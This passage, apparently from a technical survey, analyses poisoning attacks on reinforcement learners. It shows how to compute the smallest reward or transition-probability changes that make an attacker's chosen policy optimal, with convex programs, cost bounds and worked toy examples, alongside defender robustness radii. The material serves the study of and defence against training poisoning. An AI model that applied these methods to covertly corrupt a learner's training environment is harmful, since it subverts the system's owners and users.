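Operations researchers studied much the same calculation before anyone applied it to attacks, because they were concerned about unintentional errors in the rewards. *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters* (Tan and Hartman, 2011) lets the rewards depend on a few estimated quantities, such as the cost of placing an order. It calculates the percentage by which all the estimates could be wrong at once without changing the optimal policy. This percentage is the smallest value, over all alternative actions, of the gap divided by the sum of the absolute coefficients. It is the maximum-norm radius, with changes expressed as percentages.

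In the two-state example, the percentage tolerance is 1/(10 + 9), or about 5.3%. It is slightly more than 0.05 because a percentage error cannot change the zero rewards for moving. An attacker can change those rewards, so a defender should work with absolute changes.

Tan and Hartman's example is a shop that can hold up to three items and sells none, one or two per period with equal probability. The optimal policy is to restock to three items whenever fewer than two are left. The shop estimates that an order costs $40 and that running out of stock carries a penalty of $100. If only the ordering cost is uncertain, the policy remains optimal until the cost rises by 4% or falls by 46%. If both estimates may be wrong, the tolerance is 2%. The state with one item left limits the tolerance, because its value under the optimal policy is $858.50 and skipping the order once loses only $0.85.

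The tolerance falls to 1% if the errors can differ between states. Skipping an order saves the ordering cost now but makes an order in another state more likely later, so an error shared by both states partly cancels out, while separate errors can reinforce each other. Tolerance to a shared error can therefore overstate tolerance to an attacker who can edit each entry separately.

Tan and Hartman adapted their method from sensitivity analysis of linear programs, which maximize a linear function subject to linear constraints. Post and Ye (2012) explain the connection to MDPs in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*. The variables in their linear program are occupancies, up to a constant factor, and the constraints are the balance equations. Each corner of the set of allowed solutions corresponds to one deterministic policy. The simplex method,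 a standard algorithm for linear programs, moves from corner to corner. Each move changes the policy's action in one state, so a policy's neighbours are the corners next to it.

At each corner, the simplex method calculates a reduced cost for every action, which in an MDP equals Q(s,a) − V(s). The action gap of an optimal policy is the smallest absolute reduced cost among the actions it does not take. A planner that uses the simplex method has computed the reduced costs by the time it finishes, so the defender does not have to carry out the second step of the procedure separately.

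Sensitivity results for the optimal value describe how much that value changes, not how much rewards or dynamics must change before another policy becomes optimal. *On Exact Dual and Mixed-Integer Reformulations for Finite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that if every reward falls short of its best value by at most a fraction δ, the optimal value also falls by at most δ. This bound can be small even when the policy is about to change. At the first tie in the table of nearest changes, the optimal score is exactly 1, the same as before the attack. Shwartz and Altman (1991) studied the sensitivity of both the optimal cost and the optimal policy for MDPs with additional constraints.

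The simple formula for the radius depends on scores being linear in the rewards. When transition probabilities are also uncertain, comparing two policies leads to polynomial inequalities, like those in *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry* (2024).

### Ties and rounding errors

If a neighbour has the same score as the current policy, the radius is zero. Suppose a programmer adds a third action, "wait", to state A, with the same reward and transition as staying. "Always stay" now ties with a policy that waits in A, so the radius is zero although the learner loses nothing by switching. Merging the two identical actions restores the radius of 0.05. A tie caused by a state the learner never visits also gives a score margin of zero, but the action gap may still be positive in that case.

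Rounding makes exact ties hard to recognise. If each computed value may be off by up to e, each gap may be off by up to 2e, so a computed gap of 2e or less could be a tie. Banihashem and colleagues' defence has a similar problem because it must identify the neighbours that trail the target policy by exactly the attacker's margin. They recommend allowing some numerical tolerance.

If the rewards are genuine, mistaking a near-tie for a clear win does the learner little harm. When no single action improves on the policy by more than some small amount, the identity used to prove the lemma shows that no rival policy scores higher by more than that amount. The danger is that the defender reports a positive radius when the true one is zero.

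### Margins from an estimated model

A defender often has only an estimate of the rewards, so the margin computed from it is also an estimate. *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010) notes that a strategy's actual performance often differs significantly from what its designer expected, because data rarely determine the model exactly. The planner also picks the policy that looks best in the estimated model, so errors tend to exaggerate that policy's margin. Even if two policies are actually equally good, random errors will usually make one look better.

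If the transition probabilities are known and no reward estimate is off by more than e, the true maximum-norm radius is at least the estimated radius minus e. Any reward change smaller than that difference, added to the estimation error, is still less than the estimated radius.

This can require a lot of data. Suppose the rewards in the two-state example are noisy, with each record up to 0.5 above or below the average for its state-action pair. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, implies that with n independent records for a pair, the chance of an error greater than e is at most 2 exp(−2ne²). For all four averages to be within e with 95% confidence, 8 exp(−2ne²) must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(160)/(2e²).

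With an estimated radius of 0.05, the defender needs more than 1,000 records per pair to be confident that "always stay" is optimal, and about 4,060 to guarantee a true radius of 0.025. Uncertain transition probabilities would add to the error.

### Large changes that alter no optimal policy

The radius is the size of the smallest harmful change, and many larger changes are harmless. Subtracting 1,000 from both rewards for moving, for example, only increases the lead of "always stay".

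Some reward changes leave the ranking of all policies unchanged. One is potential-based shaping, which assigns a number φ(s), called a potential, to each state and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that no other kind of added reward preserves the optimal policies in every MDP, though others may do so in a particular one. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the added rewards around any cycle must sum to zero, or the learner could gain by repeating the cycle.

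Occupancies give a short proof for the discounted case. On average, shaping changes the reward for action a in state s by

f(s,a) = γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) φ(s′) − φ(s).

The change in a policy's score is d^π · f. Collecting the terms for each φ(s′) and applying the balance equation gives

d^π · f = Σ_s′ φ(s′) [γ Σ_s P(s′|s,π(s)) μ(s) − μ(s′)] = −(1 − γ) Σ_s′ d₀(s′) φ(s′).

The policy does not appear on the right-hand side, so every score changes by the same amount. Score differences and the radius therefore stay the same. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. For example, with γ = 0.9, setting φ to −50 in every state adds 5 to each reward.

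The earlier comparison of reward scales used shaped rewards of 0 for staying and −10 for moving in A, and 1 for staying and 9 for moving in B. These come from a potential of 10 in A and 0 in B. The largest change to any reward is 10, which is 200 times the radius.

So when a defender finds that someone has changed the rewards, the policy is certain to still be optimal if the change is smaller than the radius, but may or may not be if the change is larger. If the defender trusts the transition probabilities, it is better to put the new rewards into the inequalities for the policy's neighbours. For the shaped rewards, the left-hand sides are 10 × 0 + 10 − 9 × 1 = 1 and 10 × 1 − 9 − 9 × 0 = 1, the same gaps as before. If an attacker instead lowers the original reward for staying in B by 0.11, the second left-hand side becomes 10 × 0.89 − 0 − 9 × 1 = −0.1, and "always stay" is no longer optimal.

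## Computing the cheapest reward change that installs a chosen policy

Changing each reward by just over 0.05 is enough to make "always stay" suboptimal, but an attacker who wants the learner to adopt "always move" has to change each reward by more than 0.5. A simple formula gives the first number, using the neighbouring policy that needs the smallest reward change to overtake "always stay". Computing the second generally requires an optimization, because the target policy has to outperform all of its neighbours at once.

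### The attack as a convex program

If the attacker changes only the rewards, every policy keeps its original occupancy, which the attacker can calculate in advance. By the neighbour lemma, the target only has to beat |S|(|A| − 1) rivals. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore write the attack as follows, with R̂ for the altered rewards:

minimize ‖R̂ − R‖_p
subject to (d^π† − d^π′) · R̂ ≥ ε for every neighbour π′ of π†.

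The cost is a convex function of R̂ and the constraints are linear, so a standard solver can find the true minimum. With the L1 or maximum norm, the problem is a linear program. For a model with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 unknown rewards and 80 constraints.

Ma and colleagues require an action gap g instead of a score margin, and treat the action values as extra unknowns:

Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) Q(s′,π†(s′)),
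Q(s,π†(s)) ≥ Q(s,a) + g for every a ≠ π†(s).

The usual equation for optimal values is not linear because it contains the maximum over all actions in the next state. The second line guarantees that the target policy's action is the best one, so the first line can use that action's value instead of the maximum.

For the target "always move", the two constraints are:

(10/19) R̂(A,move) + (9/19) R̂(B,move) − R̂(A,stay) ≥ g,
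(10/19) R̂(B,move) + (9/19) R̂(A,move) − R̂(B,stay) ≥ g.

A learner that always moves collects the two rewards for moving in turn, and discounting gives the first one slightly more weight. Under the original rewards, both left-hand sides equal −1, so the attacker has to raise each of them by 1 + g. Adding the two requirements, with Δ for the change in each reward, gives:

Δ(A,move) + Δ(B,move) − Δ(A,stay) − Δ(B,stay) ≥ 2(1 + g).

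The left-hand side is at most the L1 norm of the change, at most twice its L2 norm, and at most four times its maximum norm. So the L1 norm must be at least 2(1 + g), the L2 norm at least 1 + g, and the maximum norm at least (1 + g)/2. Lowering both rewards for staying and raising both rewards for moving by (1 + g)/2 achieves all three minimums. With g = 1, the minimums are 4, 2 and 1, so no edit is smaller in any of these norms than the one Ma and colleagues computed. As g shrinks to zero, the minimums approach 2, 1 and 0.5.

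### The distance to a shrunken polytope

The rewards that make the target policy optimal form a polytope, as do those that make the defender's policy optimal. Requiring a score margin of ε moves each flat boundary inward by ε divided by the dual norm of the occupancy difference. The attack cost is the distance from the true rewards to this shrunken polytope.

In a two-dimensional slice of the example, staying earns x in both states and moving earns y in both. "Always move" is optimal when y ≥ x, and has an action gap of at least g when y ≥ x + g. The true rewards are (x, y) = (1, 0). The nearest rewards that make "always move" optimal are (0.5, 0.5), and the nearest that give it an action gap of at least 1 are (0, 1).

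The defender's radius is also a distance, measured from a point inside a polytope to its nearest boundary, so each boundary can be checked separately. An attacker starts outside the target's polytope and may have to cross several boundaries. Each violated constraint gives a lower bound on the size of the required reward change, equal to the constraint's shortfall divided by the dual norm of its coefficients. For "always move" with g = 1, satisfying either constraint alone requires a change of size 2 in the L1 norm, 1.63 in the L2 norm and 1 in the maximum norm. Satisfying both requires 4, 2 and 1, respectively. The maximum-norm size stays the same because changing more entries by the same amount does not increase that norm.

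According to Banihashem and colleagues, the smallest reward change in the L2 norm is a sum of the occupancy differences d^π† − d^π′, with nonnegative weights, over the neighbours π′ that end up exactly ε behind the target. In the example, with the rewards ordered as stay in A, move from A, stay in B, move from B, the two differences are (−0.95, 0.5, 0, 0.45) and (0, 0.45, −0.95, 0.5). Adding them and dividing by 0.95 gives (−1, 1, −1, 1), the edit for g = 1.

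The attack thus tends to raise rewards that the target policy collects more often than its closest rivals do, and to lower rewards that those rivals collect more often. In Ma and colleagues' grid world, the L2 attack raised rewards along the target route and lowered them along the original one. The changes were larger near the start because rewards there contribute more to the values.

Their second grid task had two goals, worth 1 and 2, and a penalty of 1 for most steps. The learner originally went to the nearer goal, worth 1. Sending it to the farther one required a reward change with an L2 norm of only 0.38, compared with a norm of 11.09 for the original rewards. The L1 attack changed 12 of the 124 rewards by a total of 1.05, so even an L1 attack may have to alter several entries.

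### Every target is reachable if rewards have no limits

An attacker who can set every reward freely can install any deterministic policy with any action gap g. Ma and colleagues prove this by giving the target policy's action in each state a reward of (1 − γ)g and every other action a reward of −γg. Following the target policy then has value (1 − γ)g/(1 − γ) = g from every state. Taking any other action once and then following the target policy has value −γg + γg = 0. The action gap is therefore g, whatever the transition probabilities are.

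The construction works because an attacker can choose the action values first and calculate the rewards afterwards. For any table of action values, the formula

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

gives the only reward function that has those values as its optimal ones. However, the result can be an expensive attack. With γ = 0.9 and g = 1, the construction gives moving a reward of 0.1 and staying a reward of −0.9. This costs 1.9 in the maximum norm, almost twice the minimum.

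A score margin also requires each neighbour to visit the state where it deviates from the target. Otherwise the two policies have equal scores whatever the rewards are.

The guarantee also depends on the attacker being able to set each reward separately and without limit. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that some target policies cannot be installed if rewards must be bounded linear functions of given features and the target's own rewards must stay the same.

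### Leaving the target's own rewards unchanged

An attack that changes rewards only for actions the target policy doesn't take can be computed without a solver. The rewards for the target policy's actions stay the same, so all its state values V(s) do too. Each changed reward R(s,a) then affects only one action value, Q(s,a), and only one constraint.

The link between score margins and action gaps turns that constraint into V(s) − Q(s,a) ≥ ε/μ_neighbour(s), where μ_neighbour(s) is the share of time that the neighbour taking action a in state s spends there. If the constraint fails, the attacker has to lower R(s,a) by the shortfall. If it holds, no change is necessary. The amount to subtract from R(s,a) is therefore

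χ(s,a) = [Q(s,a) − V(s) + ε/μ_neighbour(s)]⁺,

where [x]⁺ means x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Rakhsha and colleagues write the same quantity in terms of scores, as the amount by which the neighbour must fall, divided by μ_neighbour(s). Since each reward has its own minimum reduction, this attack has the lowest possible cost in every norm at once.

For "always move", the original rewards give V(s) = 0 and Q(s,stay) = 1. Under each neighbouring policy, the agent spends 0.95 of its time in the state where it stays, so an action gap of 1 corresponds to ε = 0.95. The formula gives 1 − 0 + 0.95/0.95 = 2. The cheapest attack of this kind therefore lowers both rewards for staying by 2, at the costs of 4, 2.83 and 2 given earlier.

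The values in the formula must be those of the target policy. Suppose the target is "stay in A, move in B". Under this policy, moving from B is worth 9, and staying once and then moving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, so reducing the reward for staying in B by slightly more than 0.1 is enough. Under the original optimal policy, moving is still worth 9 but staying in B is worth 10, so using those values would wrongly give a reduction of at least 1.

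### When this restriction raises the cost

In the maximum norm, an attack that leaves the target's own rewards unchanged is always at least twice as large as necessary. To see why, let h be half of the largest χ(s,a). If we raise every reward for the target's actions by h and lower every other reward by h, the value of following the target rises by h/(1 − γ) from every state, while the value of deviating once changes by −h + γh/(1 − γ). The gap between them grows by 2h, which satisfies every constraint.

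In the L1 norm, the restriction may not increase the attack cost. Lowering the reward for staying in A by 1 widens the gap in A by 1. Raising the reward for moving from A by 1 widens the gap in A by 10/19 and the gap in B by 9/19, a total of 1. Because both changes widen the gaps by the same total, the restricted and unrestricted attacks both have a cost of 4.

Changing the reward for one of the target policy's actions makes the attack smaller in the L1 norm if a change of 1 widens the deficient gaps by more than 1 in total. This can happen when the target policy collects that reward repeatedly and a learner that deviates would miss it. Suppose staying in B earns only 0.8, and the attacker wants "always stay". Staying in B forever is worth 8, but moving to A and staying there is worth 9. An attacker who cannot change the rewards for the target policy's actions has to lower the reward for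 moving from B by 1. Without that restriction, raising the reward for staying in B by only 0.1 has the same effect.

The difference is even larger in the maximum norm. The attacker can raise the reward for staying in B to 0.85, lower the reward for staying in A to 0.95 and lower the reward for moving from B to −0.05. Staying in B forever is then worth 8.5, and so is moving to A and staying there, because −0.05 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.5. The largest change is 0.05, a twentieth of the change the restricted attack needs.

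The sparse L1 attack in Ma and colleagues' first grid world also relied on changing a target action's reward. The only reward it raised was for the target policy's action at the goal, so an attacker limited to changing rewards for non-target actions could not have made that change.

### Lower and upper bounds

The quantity χ also gives bounds on the cost of the unrestricted attack. For learners that maximize average reward, Rakhsha and colleagues proved in 2020 that

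(α/2) · max χ ≤ ‖R̂ − R‖_p ≤ ‖χ‖_p.

The upper bound is the cost of the non-target-only attack. α measures how similar the effects of different actions are. It is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs, where overlap is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. α is 1 if every state-action pair has the same next-state distribution, and 0 if some two pairs can never lead to the same state.

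The lower bound follows from how far a reward change can spread through the action values. Suppose no reward changes by more than η, and let D be the difference between the largest and smallest change in any action value under the target policy. The immediate rewards contribute at most 2η to D. The rest comes from the values of the next states. For any two state-action pairs, at least a fraction α of the next-state probability is the same, and that part cancels out. Therefore:

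D ≤ 2η + γ(1 − α)D, or D ≤ 2η/(1 − γ + γα).

To succeed, the attack has to widen the difference between V(s) and Q(s,a) by at least χ(s,a) for every action outside the target policy. D must therefore be at least as large as the largest χ(s,a), which gives

η ≥ (1 − γ + γα)/2 · max χ.

Setting γ = 1 gives the 2020 bound. Rakhsha and colleagues added the step for discounted rewards in 2021. In the two-state example, α is 0 because staying and moving lead to different states, so the average-reward formula would give a lower bound of zero, whereas the discounted formula gives 0.05 × max χ.

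The gap between the bounds depends on α, the discount factor and the norm. A small α widens the gap because the attacker may be able to exploit differences in what the learner encounters later. When α is small, a discount factor close to 1 also widens it because later rewards count for more. The norm matters because the L1 upper bound adds up the shortfalls of all actions, while the lower bound uses only the largest one.

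In the maximum norm, the halving argument lowers the upper bound on the attack cost to (max χ)/2. The cost then lies between (1 − γ + γα)(max χ)/2 and (max χ)/2. If α = 1, the two bounds are equal and the cost is exactly (max χ)/2.

*Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts instead from the optimal action values of the original model. It defines a "robust region", a ball around the true costs (negative rewards) within which no change can install the target policy. Its radius is (1 − γ) times the distance from the original action values to the nearest ones that would make the target optimal. Ma and colleagues give a similar bound that also depends on the number of data records.

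The two approaches can disagree by a factor of ten in either direction. The table gives maximum-norm costs as the required margin approaches zero.

| Target and rewards | Lower bound from χ | Lower bound from original optimal values | Exact cost | Cost without changing the target's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always move", original rewards | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| "Stay in A, move in B", original rewards | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
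| "Always stay", staying in B earns 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

An analyst can calculate both lower bounds and use the larger. For "always move", however, both bounds are only a tenth of the true cost, so finding that cost requires solving the program.

### Comparing targeted and untargeted costs

Installing any other policy costs at least the defender's radius. When every policy visits every state, the lowest such cost approaches the radius as the required margin shrinks to zero. In the example, the two neighbours of "always stay" tie for the lowest cost, which is 0.05 in this limit.

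The reward change needed to install a particular policy can be much larger than the radius. Installing "always move" takes a change of 0.5, ten times the radius. If the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the radius falls to 0.005, but "always move" still takes a change of 0.5, a hundred times the radius. This is because it has to beat a neighbouring policy that stays in one state forever, and each step of staying earns 1 more than each step of moving, whatever the discount factor.

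A defender worried about one specific harmful policy should solve the program for that policy, because a small radius doesn't mean that a small reward change can install it. But if any departure from the current policy would be harmful, the defender should use the radius, even if the most dangerous policies require much larger changes.

### How the cost grows with the margin

The minimum attack cost never falls as the required margin increases, and each additional unit of margin raises the cost by at least as much as the one before. For example, suppose two minimum-cost attacks achieve score margins of 0.1 and 0.3. Because the constraints are linear, the average of the two altered reward functions achieves a margin of at least 0.2. By the triangle inequality, its cost is at most the average of the two costs, so the minimum cost for a margin of 0.2 is also at most that average.

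The cost rises with the margin at a rate that depends on how often the neighbouring policies visit the states where they deviate. For "always move", a score margin of ε requires an action gap of ε/0.95, so the maximum-norm cost is 0.5 + 0.53ε. A margin of 0.1 adds only about 0.05 to the cost.

The opposite happens if someone wants to strengthen "always stay", which already has a score margin of 0.05. Any margin ε up to 0.05 requires no reward change. A larger margin requires a change of 10ε − 0.5 in the maximum norm, because the neighbours spend only 0.05 of their time in the states where they deviate. Doubling the margin to 0.1 requires a change of 0.5, almost as much as installing "always move" with the same margin.

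Rakhsha and colleagues tested reward attacks on a learner that maximizes average reward in a chain of four states with two actions, "left" and "right". Each action moved the learner in the intended direction with probability 0.9, and otherwise the next state was random. Two of the states gave a reward of 0.5 and one gave −0.5, whichever action the learner took. The reward in the fourth state varied from −5 to 5. The target policy was to go right in every state, with a required score margin between 0 and 1.

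The reward attack was feasible in every case, and its cost increased with the margin. Attacks that also changed the target's own rewards could have a much lower cost than those that did not, as expected from the halving argument for the maximum norm used here. A navigation task with nine states gave the same pattern.

The theoretical bounds are far apart for the chain. Each action leads to each of the four states with a probability of at least 0.1/4 = 0.025, and the next-state distributions of two actions with different intended destinations overlap only in these minimum probabilities. So α is 4 × 0.025 = 0.1, and the 2020 lower bound is a twentieth of the maximum-norm upper bound. Solving the program exactly took about 0.01 seconds for the four-state chain and 0.8 seconds for a 100-state version, so a defender has little reason to rely on the bounds for models of this size.

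## Changing the transition dynamics, alone or together with rewards

Some attackers can change how an environment responds to actions but not its rewards. *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot whose rewards depend on built-in sensors that outsiders cannot reach. Making another policy optimal can take a much smaller change to the transitions than to the rewards, but in some MDPs no change to the transitions is enough. The smallest sufficient change is also harder to find for transitions than for rewards.

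### Why the cheapest attack is harder to find

An attack on the transitions also changes the occupancies, which a reward attack leaves fixed. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore treat the occupancies of the target policy and its neighbours as extra unknowns. The balance equation multiplies them by the altered transition probabilities P̂, which are also unknown. If the rewards can change as well, the score multiplies the occupancies by the unknown rewards R̂. Because of these products, the set of successful attacks is generally not convex, and a solver may return an attack that is smaller than all similar ones but not the smallest overall.

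For example, suppose the target policy takes a safe action, and the alternative yields a reward only if two transitions in a row succeed, with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The safe action is better whenever p₁p₂ is below 1/4. An attacker can then make the target policy optimal by setting the probabilities to 0.2 and 1, or to 1 and 0.2. Averaging these two attacks sets both probabilities to 0.6, which fails because their product is 0.36.

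The neighbour policy differs from the target only at the first step, so it takes the target's action at the second step. If the attacker does not change the target's transitions, p₂ is a constant and the condition on p₁ is linear.

### Leaving the target's transitions unchanged

The same simplification works in any MDP. A non-target-only attack does not affect the target's state values V or its reach times T, so the attacker can compute both in advance. For each state s and each action a that the target does not take, the condition for a score margin of ε becomes

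V(s) − R̂(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) ≥ (ε/n(s)) · [1 + γ Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a) T(s′,s)],

where n(s) = 1 − (1 − γ) Σ_x d₀(x) T(x,s). The left-hand side is the lead of the target's action over a in the altered model. The right-hand side is ε divided by the neighbour's share of time in s, from the shortcut formula used earlier to compute margins. The unknowns R̂ and P̂ now have only known multipliers, so the constraints are linear and the program is convex.

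Each constraint also involves only one state-action pair, so Rakhsha and colleagues split the program into |S|(|A| − 1) independent problems. With 20 states and 5 actions, that gives 80 problems, each with 20 transition probabilities and one reward to choose.

If the attacker wants an action gap of g instead of a score margin, the right-hand side is simply g. To make action a less attractive, the attacker shifts probability from its best next states to the state with the lowest value. The attacker must keep a fraction κ of each original probability, so an attack on transitions alone can raise the lead over a to at most

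V(s) − R(s,a) − γ [κ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) + (1 − κ) min V].

The smallest of these limits, over all states and non-target actions, is the largest action gap that the attack can impose. If it is negative, the attack is impossible. Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) used the same idea to give a sufficient condition for success when the learner maximizes average reward. The condition is that, wherever the target's lead over an alternative action is too small, redirecting that action can raise the lead to ε(1 + D), where D is the longest expected time the target policy takes to get from one state to another.

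### How much joint change a policy withstands

A defender needs a guarantee that also covers attacks on the current policy's own transitions. Suppose the attacker changes each reward by at most η and each row of transition probabilities by at most β in the L1 norm. Each row must still sum to 1, so the attacker can move at most β/2 of probability from one set of next states to another. This changes the expected value of the next state by at most (β/2)·span(V), where V is the current policy's original value function and span(V) is its highest value minus its lowest.

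At each step, the two changes together shift the value by at most

η + γβ·span(V)/2.

By the same discounting argument as for rewards alone, the difference between two action values can shrink by at most 2/(1 − γ) times this amount. To dislodge the policy, the attacker has to close its action gap g somewhere, which requires

2η + γβ·span(V) ≥ (1 − γ)g.

With β = 0, this is the earlier guarantee for reward attacks. With η = 0, it gives a lower bound on the dynamics radius, the smallest β at which another policy ties with the current one:

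β ≥ (1 − γ)g / (γ·span(V)).

So a policy is harder to make suboptimal by changing the transitions if all states have similar values under it. In the original two-state example, staying gives a reward of 1 in both states, so "always stay" has value 10 from either state and its span is zero. The condition becomes 2η ≥ 0.1 for any β. The attacker still has to change some reward by at least 0.05, and changing the transitions as well doesn't help, because the value is the same wherever the learner ends up.

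An attacker can't install "always move" by changing transitions either. That policy earns nothing wherever its moves lead, while staying once earns 1 immediately. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that transition attacks also fail when all rewards are nearly equal. Scores are weighted averages of rewards, so if all rewards lie within ε of each other, no transitions can produce a score margin above ε.

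### An example in which transitions matter

Suppose the reward for staying in B is now 2 instead of 1. Staying in B forever is worth 20, and moving there from A is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. Staying in A forever is worth 10, so the optimal policy is "move in A, stay in B". The attacker wants the learner to adopt "always stay" instead. Under this target policy, staying is already the better action in B, where moving is worth 9, but in A staying is worth 8 less than moving.

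First, suppose the attacker can change only the actions that the target doesn't take. If moving from A succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the learner in A, moving is worth

0.9 × [20q + 10(1 − q)] = 9 + 9q.

Staying is at least as good as moving if q is at most 1/9. Reducing q from 1 to 1/9 lowers one transition probability by 8/9 and raises another by the same amount, an L1 change of 16/9. An attacker who can change only rewards would have to cut the reward for moving from A by 8.

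But the transition attack can't impose an action gap above 1, because moving from A is still worth 9 even if it never succeeds. If the attacker must keep a fraction κ of the original probability, this limit falls to 1 − 9κ. A reward attack has no such limit, and could impose a gap of 2 by cutting the reward by 10.

If the start state is A or B with equal probability, the condition for a score margin of ε is 1 − 9q ≥ ε(2 + 18q), which is linear in q. A margin of 0.1 requires q to be at most 0.074. The largest possible margin is 0.5, at q = 0.

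The attack becomes cheaper if the attacker can also change the target's own transitions. Suppose that staying in A takes the learner to B with probability x, and staying in B takes it to A with probability y. Under "always stay", the difference between the values of B and A is then

V(B) − V(A) = 1/(0.1 + 0.9(x + y)),

and the lead of staying over moving in A is 1 + 0.9(x − q)(V(B) − V(A)). The lead is at least zero when

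q ≤ 1/9 + 2x + y.

The table gives the cheapest attacks as the required margin approaches zero.

| Attack | Moving from A succeeds | Staying in A leads to B | Staying in B leads to A | Largest change to a row | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-target actions only | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 16/9 | 16/9 |
| Smallest change to any one row | 7/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| Smallest total change | 1 | 4/9 | 0 | 8/9 | 8/9 |

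Protecting the target's transitions therefore multiplies the attack cost by four in the maximum norm and by two in the L1 norm. It also lowers the largest action gap the attacker can impose. Without that protection, the attacker could make staying in A always lead to B and moving from A always fail. Staying would then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 and moving 0.9 × 19 = 17.1, so the gap would be slightly less than 1.9 after accounting for κ.

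The same example shows how cautious the joint guarantee can be. The current policy, "move in A, stay in B", has an action gap of 0.8 and a value span of 2, so the guarantee is that an attacker needs 2η + 1.8β ≥ 0.08. The exact condition for a tie is

2η + 1.8β = 0.8.

The attacker reaches it by raising the reward for staying in A by η, lowering the rewards for moving from A and staying in B by η, and changing the transitions of those three actions by β each. The guarantee has the right trade-off between reward and transition changes but is ten times too low. As with "always move" earlier, the two paths being compared overlap, so most of the attacker's changes cancel out.

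### Attacks that need both kinds of change

Sometimes neither changing the rewards nor changing the dynamics is enough alone. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with runs of two steps and two states, which I will call 1 and 2.

Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, and switching gives a reward of 1 from either state. The target policy stays in both states. The attacker must leave the rewards for staying unchanged and keep all other rewards between 0 and 1.

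Staying twice in state 1 earns 0.5. Changing only the rewards isn't enough to make staying optimal, because a learner that switches to state 2 and then stays there earns 0.6 even if the attacker removes the reward for switching. Changing only the transitions isn't enough either, because at the last step switching earns more than staying wherever it leads. But the attacker can do both, removing the rewards for switching and making the switch from state 1 succeed with probability p. Switching and then staying then earns 0.25 + 0.35p, which is less than 0.5 if p is below 5/7.

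### Bounds on the cost of a joint attack

Rakhsha and colleagues proved a lower bound on the cost of installing a target policy through any mix of changes:

Cost ≥ (1 − γ + γκα) · max χ₀ / (2/C_r + γ·span(V)/C_p).

Here V contains the target policy's original values, and χ₀ is the amount by which the target policy's action falls short of each alternative. As before, α is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs.

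The proof resembles the derivation of the joint condition, but the attacker must overcome the target's largest shortfall instead of the current policy's action gap. An attack of cost C can change each reward by at most C/C_r and each row of transitions by at most C/C_p. Substituting these limits for η and β gives the denominator. The bound also has an overlap term, which the simpler condition leaves out. Because the attacker must keep a fraction κ of every transition probability, the overlap in the altered model is at least κα. With κ = 0.0001, as in the paper's experiments, this term adds almost nothing.

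In the modified example, the target "always stay" has a span of 10 and a largest shortfall of 8, and α is 0. With C_r = 3 and C_p = 1, the lower bound is 0.8/(2/3 + 9), or about 0.083. The true cost in the maximum norm is 4/9, or about 0.44, and the lowest-cost attack changes only transitions. An attacker limited to rewards would have to change three of them by 0.4 each, at a cost of 1.2. A defender who checks only reward attacks would overestimate the cost by a factor of almost three.

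For the upper bound, Rakhsha and colleagues construct an attack that leaves the target's own rewards and transitions unchanged. Cutting the reward for an action by 1 costs C_r and lowers its value by 1. Moving a probability m from a next state of value v to the lowest-valued state costs 2C_p·m and lowers the action's value by γm(v − min V). Changing transitions is therefore more efficient as long as

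γ·C_r·(v − min V) > 2C_p.

For each action that needs to become less attractive, the attack goes through the next states from the highest value to the lowest. While the inequality holds, it cuts each state's probability to κ times the original and moves the removed probability to the lowest-valued state. It stops before lowering the action's value more than necessary, then cuts the reward to make up the difference. If the goal is a score margin, the attack must lower the value slightly more, because changing the transitions also changes how often the neighbour policy visits the state.

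Suppose the attacker wants "always stay" to have an action gap of 2 in the modified example, so the value of moving from A has to fall by 10. With C_r = 3 and C_p = 1, the left-hand side of the inequality is 27 and the right-hand side is 2, so the attack changes the transitions first. Ignoring the small fraction κ, it makes moving from A always fail, which lowers the value by 9 at a cost of 2. It then lowers the reward by 1, which costs another 3, for a total of 5. Changing only the reward would cost 30.

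The construction's attack cost can be higher than necessary because it moves either almost all of a next state's probability or none of it. For an action gap just above zero, the value of moving has to fall by slightly more than 8. Making the move always fail would lower it by 9, which is too much, so the construction leaves the transitions unchanged and cuts the reward, for an attack cost of about 24. Solving the convex program instead gives the partial shift, which has an attack cost of about 1.78.

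### The chain and navigation experiments

Rakhsha and colleagues tested joint attacks on the four-state chain and nine-state navigation task from their earlier work, this time with discounting (γ = 0.99). With their cost weights of C_r = 3 and C_p = 1, moving probability from one next state to another is more efficient than cutting a reward when the two states' values differ by more than about 0.67.

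A heuristic search extends the attack to the target's own transitions. For transition-only attacks, it generates a set of changes to those transitions that raise the target's score, solves the convex program for each change, and keeps the result with the lowest attack cost. For joint attacks, it first finds a reward-only attack and a transition-only attack, blends each with the original model to different degrees, and solves the convex program for every combination.

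In both environments, joint attacks could have a much lower attack cost than attacks on rewards or transitions alone, or than joint attacks that left the target's own rewards and transitions unchanged. Like the reward attacks described earlier, joint attacks succeeded at every margin tested, but transition-only attacks on the chain failed above ε = 0.75. Rakhsha and colleagues found a similar limit of 0.85 in the 2020 experiments with average reward.

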